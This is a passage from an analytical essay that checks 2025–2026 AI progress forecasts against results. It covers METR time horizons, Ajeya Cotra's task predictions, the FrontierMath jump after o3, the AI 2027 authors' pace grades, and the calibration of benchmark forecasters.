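Results from the next generation of models support that argument. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts at four RE-Bench optimisation problems in METR's suite, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours, the record that led Cotra to abandon her forecast, drops to just over 7 hours without the suite's public tasks, mostly because of RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are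 legitimate.

### Long tasks that are hard to check

Forecasts based on METR's suite can be too low for some kinds of work and too high for others. Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) looks at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt had expected AI's 50% horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. By March 2026, he thought it was about 20 times as long, between a month and several years.

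An AI system can write its own tests for a task of this kind and keep working until the program passes them, so it can fix most of its mistakes. Greenblatt tried this on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work, but the code quality was low and it made some poor choices about what to do first. He thought horizons at a 90% success rate were far shorter.

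Greenblatt estimated that horizons were two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies than on METR's suite, and he did not think this gap was growing quickly. Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI in 2026 to argue that both AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He says OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either would predict.

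Naam's evidence is about how well METR's tasks represent real work, so it can't show whether forecasts of METR's own figures were too high. AI 2027 used the horizons to predict when AI would take over AI research, and Naam's evidence is more relevant to that prediction. The company data may also understate progress if staff give AI harder work as it improves.

Other tests from November 2026 showed similar weaknesses. In METR's update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

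### Parties, weddings and proofs

Cotra's January post also included forecasts for five pairs of practical and creative tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task in each pair by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. In August, she reviewed these forecasts on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

| Task | Cotra's forecast | Her view in mid-August 2026 |
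|---|---|---|
| Play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | 20% | Not done |
| Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a short prompt | 80% | Not shown, but on track |
| Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not done, but possible by December |
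| Make a simple visual novel with two hours of play | 80% | Probably done |
| Make an excellent text adventure with ten hours of play | 20% | Not done |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Done |
| Write a paper worthy of a top mathematics or theory journal | 20% | Done in spirit |

Event planning was the weakest category. Cotra thought a children's party should be very easy for AI, since agents seemed to have every skill it required, but she could find no example of one doing the whole job. Such a party might already be possible with more setup and expense than most parents would accept. She was much more confident that AI could not yet plan an entire wedding, because companies would have good commercial reasons to offer the service and she expected she would have heard about the first one. She blamed these failures on poor reliability and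 judgement.

Progress in mathematics was well ahead of Cotra's forecasts. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July, and agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could verify. She did not count the last forecast as clearly met because people who replied to her on X doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the papers themselves.

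Cotra had expected AI to manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. With more than four months left, it had clearly or probably managed three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones. She estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she noted also makes them easier for AI. Her estimate may therefore be too high for work like event planning, which depends on other people and has no automatic test of success.

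## Did one large jump make forecasters too optimistic?

OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 made forecasters somewhat too optimistic about one benchmark, FrontierMath, but it also corrected a much larger underestimate. In the AI Digest survey, forecasts for the end of 2025 made before the announcement were about 30 points too low, while those made afterwards were about 10 points too high.

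### Before and after the announcement

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Before o3, no system had solved more than 2% of them. The survey's background notes quoted Fields Medalist Terence Tao, who thought that, in the near term, solving them would take a specialist, or someone like a graduate student working with AI and algebra software. Then OpenAI said that o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems.

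The survey was open for about three weeks before this news and a month after it, which makes it a rough natural experiment. Different people answered before and after, and excitement over o3 may have attracted respondents who expected fast progress. The organisers also added o3's result to the reference scores they showed respondents, so a higher forecast in January could reflect a changed view of AI or just the higher reference score.

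The median forecast rose from about 10% before o3 was announced to about 50% afterward. These estimates are based on Epoch AI's description of the earlier median as "around 30% below" the final score of 40.7% and the later one as "around 10% too high". Those figures must be percentage points. If they were shares of the final score, the earlier median would have been 28.5%, but Binksmith and colleagues wrote that o3's score of 24% had already passed it.

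The survey's overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it pooled answers from before and after the announcement and fell between the two groups' typical answers. With a different mix of early and late answers, the same opinions would have produced a less accurate median.

Prediction markets also moved sharply. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* originally grouped all scores of 30% or more into one range. By mid-January 2025, traders gave that range an 89% chance. Manifold opened a replacement with finer ranges, explaining that AI had already exceeded expectations. In a small cash-prize version on Manifold, which closed in February, 14 traders gave a 59% chance to a score of 50% or more. Their prices imply a median of about 56%, 15 points too high. On Metaculus' question of the same name, the latest estimate from 22 people was much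 closer, at 42.4%, but it is undated and they may have made it late in the year.

Binksmith and colleagues say that forecasts on the other benchmarks were generally more optimistic after the announcement. The survey listed no o3 score for Cybench or OSWorld, so higher forecasts on those two would have come from a changed view of AI in general or from a different set of respondents. The overall median forecasts for both were still too low, so extra optimism probably improved accuracy there. It probably reduced accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, where some respondents took o3's 72% as a sign that the benchmark would soon saturate.

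### How large was the jump?

o3's jump from 2% to 24% was 22 points, not much more than the 16.7-point rise over the following year. In log-odds, calculated as ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for a score *p*, the jump was much larger than the later rise.

- 2%: ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = −3.89
- 24%: ln(0.24 ÷ 0.76) = −1.15
- 40.7%: ln(0.407 ÷ 0.593) = −0.38

With o3, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems doubled about four times, a jump of 2.74 in log-odds. In all of 2025, it doubled only about once more, a rise of 0.78.

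People who answered after the announcement expected progress to slow. They forecast a rise from 24% to 50%, a gain of 1.15 in log-odds, which is less than half of what o3 had just added. It is also less than the 1.69 that the earlier respondents had expected when they forecast a rise from 2% to about 10%. Actual progress was even slower than the later group expected.

However, log-odds are very sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. The jump would have been 3.44 if the true score before o3 had been 1%, and 2.32 if it had been 3%. The 2% figure came from a preliminary evaluation with a single trial, so it could be off by a percentage point.

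o3's own score is a bigger problem. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power for each answer, according to BusinessGhana. The survey's organisers listed 24%, their guess at what o3 would score for about the cost of human work, and marked it as unconfirmed. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found a score of only about 10%, as Gülen reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025). OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure close to this one, but the higher figure got the attention. Epoch AI later gave 18.7% as the highest score in its own tests of o3.

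| Score used for o3 | Jump from 2%, in log-odds | Rise to 40.7%, in log-odds | Rise as a share of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (survey organisers' estimate) | 2.74 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 18.7% (highest in Epoch AI's tests) | 2.42 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| About 10% (Epoch AI, April 2025) | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.07 |

If the lowest score, 10%, is the starting point, progress in 2025 slightly exceeded the jump, so progress did not slow. But the released o3 used less computing power than the version OpenAI announced, so 10% understates the capability that existed in December 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists other possible reasons for the gap, including a better harness at OpenAI and a different selection of problems (180 rather than 290).

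Epoch AI also changed its test on 13 November 2025, giving models ten times as many tokens per problem because they were increasingly running out. The larger allowance may explain some of the rise from 10% to 40.7%.

OpenAI's own reported scores, which avoid a change of tester, rose from just over 25% for o3 to 40.3% for GPT-5.2, a gain of about 0.7 in log-odds. OpenAI called the GPT-5.2 score a new record. These results support the view that a large jump was followed by a much slower year, although OpenAI may have used different amounts of computing power in the two tests.

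OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and could see most of the solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Later results show little sign of one. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld, a difference that was not statistically significant.

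### Experts who expected more

The researcher who analysed the survey for Epoch AI had made a similar error. In May 2025, he wrote that he expected the FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he still thinks a forecast of 75% "wasn't unreasonable" at the time. About a quarter of the problems were undergraduate level, half were graduate level and a quarter were research level, so models that could solve most of the graduate problems would score close to 75%. Simulations based on the little data available also allowed for high scores.

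Going from 24% to 75% requires a gain of 2.25 in log-odds, more than four fifths the size of the o3 jump. He now thinks he made two mistakes. The first was to expect the difficulty levels to cleanly separate the problems AI could solve from those it couldn't. They didn't, partly because a model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument. The second was to give too much weight to o3's release, which he considers a common but slight error among the survey's respondents.

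*Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a blog post from early 2025 by an employee of the European AI Office, describes a different overreaction. The writer was alarmed by o3's 25% score on FrontierMath and asked Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's main developer, about it. Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). OpenAI then released a smaller model, o3-mini, and reported that it solved 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool. As far as the writer knew, o3-mini could not solve a single recent IMO problem.

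The post's main explanation is that FrontierMath requires answers that software can check, while the IMO requires proofs. Problems with a numerical answer often depend on recognising a standard idea and calculating correctly. Another explanation, which Glazer gave in the comments, is that OpenAI had let its model reason for far longer than users could let it, and the model was often good at catching its mistakes in that time. In Epoch AI's own test, o3-mini scored 11%.

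The writer and Glazer had inferred too much about mathematical ability from one FrontierMath score, rather than forecasting too high a score. But anyone who concluded that AI was still far from an IMO gold medal was soon proved wrong too, when AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, although they all failed the hardest problem.

### The cost of discounting jumps

The forecasts made before o3 show how people can underestimate progress when they leave no room for a jump. Their median for the end of 2025 was out of date before the end of 2024. Cotra's forecasts, also made before o3, were mostly too high, but she noted on Planned Obsolescence that her FrontierMath forecast was an exception and had been too low.

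Forecasters can also become too cautious after a jump. By late October 2025, the 113 traders in the main version of the replacement market on Manifold gave a 57% chance that the final score would be below 35%, and only a 9% chance that it would be between 40% and 45%, where it ended up. They may have been partly unlucky, since Epoch AI raised its token limit about two weeks later. The trader who argued against a 36-point rise on ARC-AGI-2 was also too cautious.

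Those who answered the survey after o3 may also have been closer than their 10-point miss suggests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 correction that changed 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed another five. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores on the corrected problems were "higher across the board".

As a hypothetical example, if a fifth of the original problems were unsolvable as written, a score of 40.7% would be 51% of the solvable problems, about what the later respondents forecast. o3's 24% would become 30%, and the gain during 2025 would rise only from 0.78 to 0.88 in log-odds. Faulty problems could therefore account for the whole overestimate, but progress would still have been much slower after the jump. The later group's forecast was not wrong for long, since GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original problems early in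 2026.

### Three ways to extrapolate

After a large jump, a forecaster could keep the old forecast, expect progress to continue at the speed of the jump, or expect it to resume its earlier pace from the new level.

FrontierMath was less than two months old when OpenAI announced o3, so it had almost no earlier trend. The best substitute is the progress that respondents expected before the announcement, from 2% to about 10% in a year, a gain of 8 points or 1.69 in log-odds. If the score kept rising at the speed of the o3 jump, it would gain another 22 points about every two months and reach 100% by the summer. A milder extrapolation assumes only one more jump of the same size during the year.

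| Rule | Forecast for the end of 2025, using points | Forecast using log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the jump | 10% | 10% |
| Continue at the speed of the jump | 100% | Almost 100% |
| Expect one more jump of the same size | 46% | 83% |
| Return to the earlier expected pace from 24% | 32% | 63% |

The result was 40.7%. A forecast that ignored the jump would have been about 30 points too low, and one that assumed progress would continue at the jump's speed would have been almost 60 points too high. A forecast that started from the new level but returned to the earlier pace would have missed by 9 or 22 points, depending on the scale. In this case, it was therefore better to accept the new level without expecting the jump's speed to last.

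But the choice of scale matters about as much as the choice of rule. Assuming one more jump of the same size gives the most accurate forecast in the table if the jump is measured in percentage points, but one of the worst if it is measured in log-odds. The starting score matters too. If the starting score is the 10% that Epoch AI measured for the released o3, returning to the earlier pace in log-odds gives 38%, less than three points below the result, although nobody had that measurement when the survey closed.

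ARC-AGI-2 scores, by contrast, kept rising quickly after a large jump. The best score rose from 54% in December 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, a gain of about 1.5 in log-odds. By mid-2026, a harness had reached 95.1%, a further gain of about 1.3. A forecaster who had learned from FrontierMath to expect a slow year after a jump would probably have forecast too low a score.

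## Which forecasters overestimated most?

Two sets of 2025 forecasts clearly leaned too high. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts in the AI Digest survey were too high on nearly every benchmark, and AI progress was about two thirds as fast as AI 2027 projected. Yet Cotra came third on the survey's leaderboard, and some of AI 2027's authors had expected events to move more slowly than in their scenario.

### How AI 2027's authors graded it

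In early 2026, AI Futures Project calculated pace ratios for 15 numerical predictions in its scenario, AI 2027. One was for OpenAI's valuation, which was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. AI 2027 predicted that valuations would reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI's reached that level in October. The rise took about six months instead of the predicted two to three, so the pace ratio is a little under a half. One of the graders gave it as 44% in a reply to a post on the blog Second Thoughts.

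By contrast, OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. The grader wrote that the valuation and revenue grades averaged 80%. If that is a simple average, revenue grew at about 116% of the forecast pace.

AI Futures Project then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories. The results ranged from 58% to 66%, and it summarised them as roughly 65%. The figures for the individual predictions are higher, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

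The difference comes from compute, the processing power that AI companies have for training and running models. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and most of these were on pace. If those seven had an average ratio of exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged 0.53 for the overall mean to be 0.75. The median depends even more on compute, because it is the eighth of the 15 values in order, and seven values close to 1 nearly determine it.

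The group prefers the category averages because they give compute less weight. It is most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, and it can track capability directly. The lower figure is also better for judging benchmark forecasts, since a company can build data centres on schedule while its models score lower than expected. But a category with one or two predictions counts as much as the compute category, which has seven, so a single bad forecast can change the total a lot.

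AI 2027 overestimated "uplift", the factor by which AI tools speed up AI research, at the time it was published, but was perhaps less wrong about how fast uplift would grow. METR later published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. The trial led the forecasters to lower their estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old estimate for the start, which made uplift seem to have barely grown. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project wrote that uplift had grown significantly during 2025, and that the grade given to the forecast was "arguably" too harsh.

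The group also judged that most of the scenario's descriptions were on pace. Among the exceptions was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the group thought was two months at most. One reader found these grades generous. Many of the descriptions concern the fictional model Agent-1, which seemed to need an 80% time horizon of 40 to 167 hours on the group's graph. The best model of 2025 had a horizon of about one hour. A description such as "impressive in theory but unreliable in practice" fits a wide range of models, so it is a weak test of the pace of progress.

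The scenario's takeoff, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, spans 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace ratio of 0.65 moves the takeoff to 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so it adjusted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The grade rose during 2026

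By the summer, the group thought AI was catching up with the scenario. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace of progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure.

| Grading | Method | Pace compared with AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Averages of categories | 58% to 66% |
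| Early 2026 | Median of single predictions | 84% |
| Early 2026 | Mean of single predictions | 75% |
| August 2026 | Several methods | 70% to 90% |

Part of the increase may come from a change in the list of predictions. The August grading left out the benchmark scores forecast for mid-2025, including the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified, and the compute forecasts for late 2025. This is reasonable for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it makes the August figure a poor guide to the forecasters' accuracy, which should be judged on their earlier misses too.

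Some of the increase was real. The grader on Second Thoughts noted that revenue had moved further ahead of the forecast and that valuation had gone from 44% to about on trend in a few months. A ratio that can change that quickly is weak evidence about the forecaster when it is based on only one or two numbers.

The August grading also covered public concern about AI, where the scenario was furthest off. The survey used for the grading showed no increase, but AI seemed much more prominent to Lifland and his co-authors than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. The low score pulls down the average, although public opinion has little to do with how quickly models improve.

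In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that uplift, the acceleration of AI progress due to AI itself, is five months ahead of the scenario if two METR figures are right. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, uplift had been far behind the other capability measures.

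The evidence for this is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic then redacted the most important data, which it called proprietary. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the five-month lead would probably disappear at the low end. Naam's opposing evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, with little or none from Anthropic, so the two sides rely mostly on evidence from different companies.

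A forecast of 85% for August 2025 was too high even if progress was twice as fast a year later.

### Did the authors believe their own dates?

A common objection to these grades is that the AI 2027 scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast, and answered "Sort of no". The team's medians ranged from 2028 to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly.

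The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, the most likely year, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. A mode can be much earlier than a median. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% later, spread thinly over many years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that human-level AI will arrive after 2027.

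Kokotajlo and colleagues were not consistent in public about whether the scenario's dates were their median or modal forecasts. They introduced the scenario as their "best guess" and gave predictive accuracy as their goal. In November 2025, they added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". In his AXRP interview the following summer, Lifland said "we could debate" whether the dates stood for the median or the mode.

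AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's April 2025 median for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027. Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the waiting time to each author's median gives the pace of progress his median implied, as a fraction of the scenario's pace. This assumes that each median falls in the middle of its year and that progress is slower by the same factor throughout.

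| | Human-level AI | Months after April 2025 | Implied pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Mid-2027 | 27 | 1.00 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | 39 | 0.69 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | 75 | 0.36 |

On these assumptions, the 65% pace of 2025 was close to the pace Kokotajlo's median implied and nearly twice the pace Lifland's implied. An author who said in April 2025 that the scenario was too fast was right, but the grade is not evidence that his own forecast was also too fast.

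The calculation does less to defend the predicted benchmark scores. Someone can expect AGI in 2031 because the last steps will be slow, and still expect models to do as well in 2025 as the scenario describes. The forecasters published no separate, lower forecasts for SWE-bench Verified or OSWorld in mid-2025, so it seems fair to treat the scenario's scores as ordinary point forecasts, and its later dates as a fast scenario whose speed can be compared with actual progress.

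Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their medians later. Kokotajlo's moved to the end of 2029 by August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026, while Lifland's moved to 2035. Lifland's reasons included METR's trial with developers and errors in the group's forecasting model. Several newspapers made the change look larger than it was by comparing the old mode of 2027 with the new medians. For Kokotajlo, that comparison gives a delay of more than three years instead of about two and a half.

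Those later medians may have been an overcorrection. In August 2026, Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development much.

### Good forecasters who overshot

Cotra has the most one-sided benchmark record of any forecaster who published a scorecard. On Planned Obsolescence, the only exception she named was FrontierMath.

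Cotra's misses set her apart from the survey's other respondents on Cybench and OSWorld, where the median forecasts were too low. The median forecast for Cybench was 62%, and the result was 82%. If Cotra overestimated Cybench progress, she must have forecast more than 82%, which is over 20 points above the median. It is less certain that she overestimated OSWorld progress, because the first published result of 66.3% was later corrected to 72.6%. A forecast of 70%, for instance, would have been too high against the first figure but too low against the corrected one.

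Despite this, Cotra came third on the leaderboard, according to Epoch AI. The ranking is based on how close forecasts were to the results, whether too high or too low, and it covers more than benchmarks. For example, a forecast of 90% for Cybench would have been eight points too high, but the median forecast was 20 points too low. Cotra could be too optimistic on most questions and still beat people whose errors went in both directions.

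She was surprised to have overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated how useful AI is, since people are usually said to do the opposite. She forecast about $17 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached about $30.5 billion. A low starting figure explains some of the gap. She had multiplied the survey's $4.5 billion by about 3.8, and applying the same multiple to a later estimate of $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion.

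Cotra's forecasts for 2026 stayed closer to existing trends. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one capability index. The best model scored 154 in January 2026, and the index had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra forecast 169. If she was correcting for her overshoot in 2025, she may have gone too far, at least in software engineering. By March, she had called her January forecasts in that area much too conservative.

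The staff of the AI Futures Project had a similar record. The project reported how three members who had shared their names ranked among 413 forecasters.

| Forecaster | Overall rank | Rank among those who answered at the same stage | Weakest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | 8th of 275, after o3 | SWE-bench Verified |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | 14th of 275, after o3 | RE-Bench |
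| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | 8th of 138, before o3 | RE-Bench |

All three overestimated the result on the question where they did worst. On RE-Bench, the median forecast was almost exactly right, so anyone noticeably more optimistic did worse than the crowd. On Cybench, the same optimism helped, and the staff did particularly well. The staff also did well on public concern about AI, which rose more slowly than the crowd expected, so their success didn't come from guessing high on everything.

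These three may not represent the whole staff. The list leaves out anyone who kept their name private, including Lifland.

### Do people who expect human-level AI soon overshoot?

Epoch AI compared survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to give higher benchmark forecasts but was hardly less accurate, which suggests that short timelines did not cause the overestimates.

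| Expected date | Mean score on the benchmarks | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 or earlier | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

Higher scores are better, and individual scores on the leaderboard run from about −6 to 2, so a gap of 0.07 is tiny. Epoch AI's significance test gave a *p*-value of 0.39, which means that if the groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

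Higher forecasts are not necessarily less accurate when a group's forecasts are too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. The actual results were about 81% on SWE-bench Verified and 82% on Cybench. A hypothetical group that forecast 92% and 72% would have been about 11 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 10 too low on Cybench. Another that forecast 84% and 64% would have been about 3 points too high and 18 too low. Each group's errors add up to about 21 points, although the first group's forecasts were 8 points higher on both benchmarks.

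The test can't show that expected dates make no difference. All respondents forecast the same five benchmarks for the same year, so different results on a few benchmarks could have favoured one group, however many people answered. If most scores had fallen short of the forecasts, people with short timelines would have done worse. The comparison also includes few real sceptics. Because 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, most of the "later" group expected it within 10 years of the "sooner" group's cut-off.

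People who expect human-level AI to arrive late don't always forecast low benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is several decades away. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between him and Lifland is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards such AI. Two people can therefore forecast the same score for December and disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

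This also makes the survey's accuracy weaker evidence about timelines. People who expected human-level AI later were about as accurate on benchmarks as the others, so their scores support a later date just as well as the median date of 2030. AI Futures Project noted that this median, combined with respondents' roughly correct benchmark forecasts, "would naively indicate" that human-level AI is on track for 2030.

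## Do the overestimates offset the underestimates?

The overestimates were too few and too small to offset the underestimates. The best-known overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, came from the AI Digest survey for 2025. But the same survey's median forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percentages were about 6.6 points too low on average. Several other groups underestimated progress by more.

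In the table, a positive error means the forecast was too high. The baselines are the organisers' figures for the end of 2024. The SWE-bench Verified baseline excludes o3's disputed 71.7%.

| Benchmark | Baseline score | Median forecast | Result | Error | Share of forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | 0.73 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.06 |
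| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | 1.04 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | 1.35 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20.0 | 1.74 |

On average, the forecasts for the four percentage benchmarks were 6.55 points too low ((7.1 − 0.7 − 12.6 − 20) ÷ 4 = −6.55). RE-Bench uses a different scale, so it can't be included in the average, but its forecast was also slightly low.

The mean error is still negative, at about −3 points, even with the strictest estimate of the OSWorld result, which is about 59%. That estimate excludes best-of-N runs and rests on the assumption that the 2025 revision made the test easier.

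Removing Cybench makes a much larger difference, leaving a mean error of only −2.1 points across the other three benchmarks. In log-odds, the SWE-bench Verified forecast was 0.55 too high and the OSWorld forecast was 0.57 too low, so those two errors almost cancel. The Cybench forecast was 1.03 too low and accounts for nearly all of the remaining difference. The survey is therefore good evidence that people underestimated Cybench, but much weaker evidence that they tended to forecast low in general.

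### What went wrong on Cybench

Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions, in which teams look for flaws in software and exploit them. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest task and almost 25 hours on the hardest. AI systems must complete each task without guidance on the intermediate steps. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so the median forecast was about eight tasks too low.

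Part of the error probably came from an outdated baseline. Binksmith and colleagues gave respondents a baseline of 35%, but OpenAI's o1 had already scored 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the miss. This assumes that respondents reasoned from the baseline, and some may have just picked a number that sounded right.

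Epoch AI found two other likely causes in the explanations that a few dozen respondents wrote. Some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench might also help real attackers, and publishing the score would invite scrutiny. Respondents who expected this could have judged the models' abilities correctly and still forecast too low a score. Their argument does not account for outside testers, such as the US AI Safety Institute, which had tested o1.

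By May 2025, there were clear signs that the forecast was too low. On OpenAI's own set of professional hacking tasks, o1 had scored 23%, o3 had scored 58%, and Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for online research, had scored 70%.

### How often the intervals contained the result

A median forecast can be far from the result without surprising forecasters who allowed for a wide range of results. Epoch AI calculated, for the benchmarks and two other questions, how many of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result.

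| Question | Usable intervals | Share containing the result | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% | Too high |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% | Slightly too low |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% | Too low |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% | Almost exact |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% | Too low |
| Public concern about AI | 111 | 73.0% | Too high |
| AI companies' revenue | 111 | 57.7% | Too low |

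SWE-bench Verified had the highest share of intervals that contained the result, so few of the people who gave intervals were surprised. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost exactly right, but nearly a quarter of the intervals missed the result. Many of those intervals probably came from people who answered before o3, when the median forecast was about 10%.

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, almost exactly what it should be, but this is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks. If every respondent had given the same interval, the share on each benchmark would have been either 0% or 100%, and we could have learned little from five benchmarks about whether the intervals were the right width. The respondents actually gave different intervals, so the shares were less extreme, but all the respondents were forecasting the same five results. With other results, the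 average could easily have been 65% or 95%.

Respondents did worst on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which respondents had given only a 30% chance. But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI compared this error to economists' common complaint that technologists overestimate the importance of their technology.

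### Forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Earlier groups underestimated benchmark progress by much more. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began running forecasting contests on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a forecast of 12.7% for the best MATH score by June 2022, and says many forecasters thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the actual scores on such benchmarks were far into the upper tail of the forecasts.

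Steinhardt's own forecasts for the next contest had almost no bias. The best MATH score in 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so his median was slightly too high. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the best score of 86.4% was at his 66th percentile, so his median was slightly too low. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts also improved by the second year, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

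In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities that each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY, in the third row, tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.

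| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

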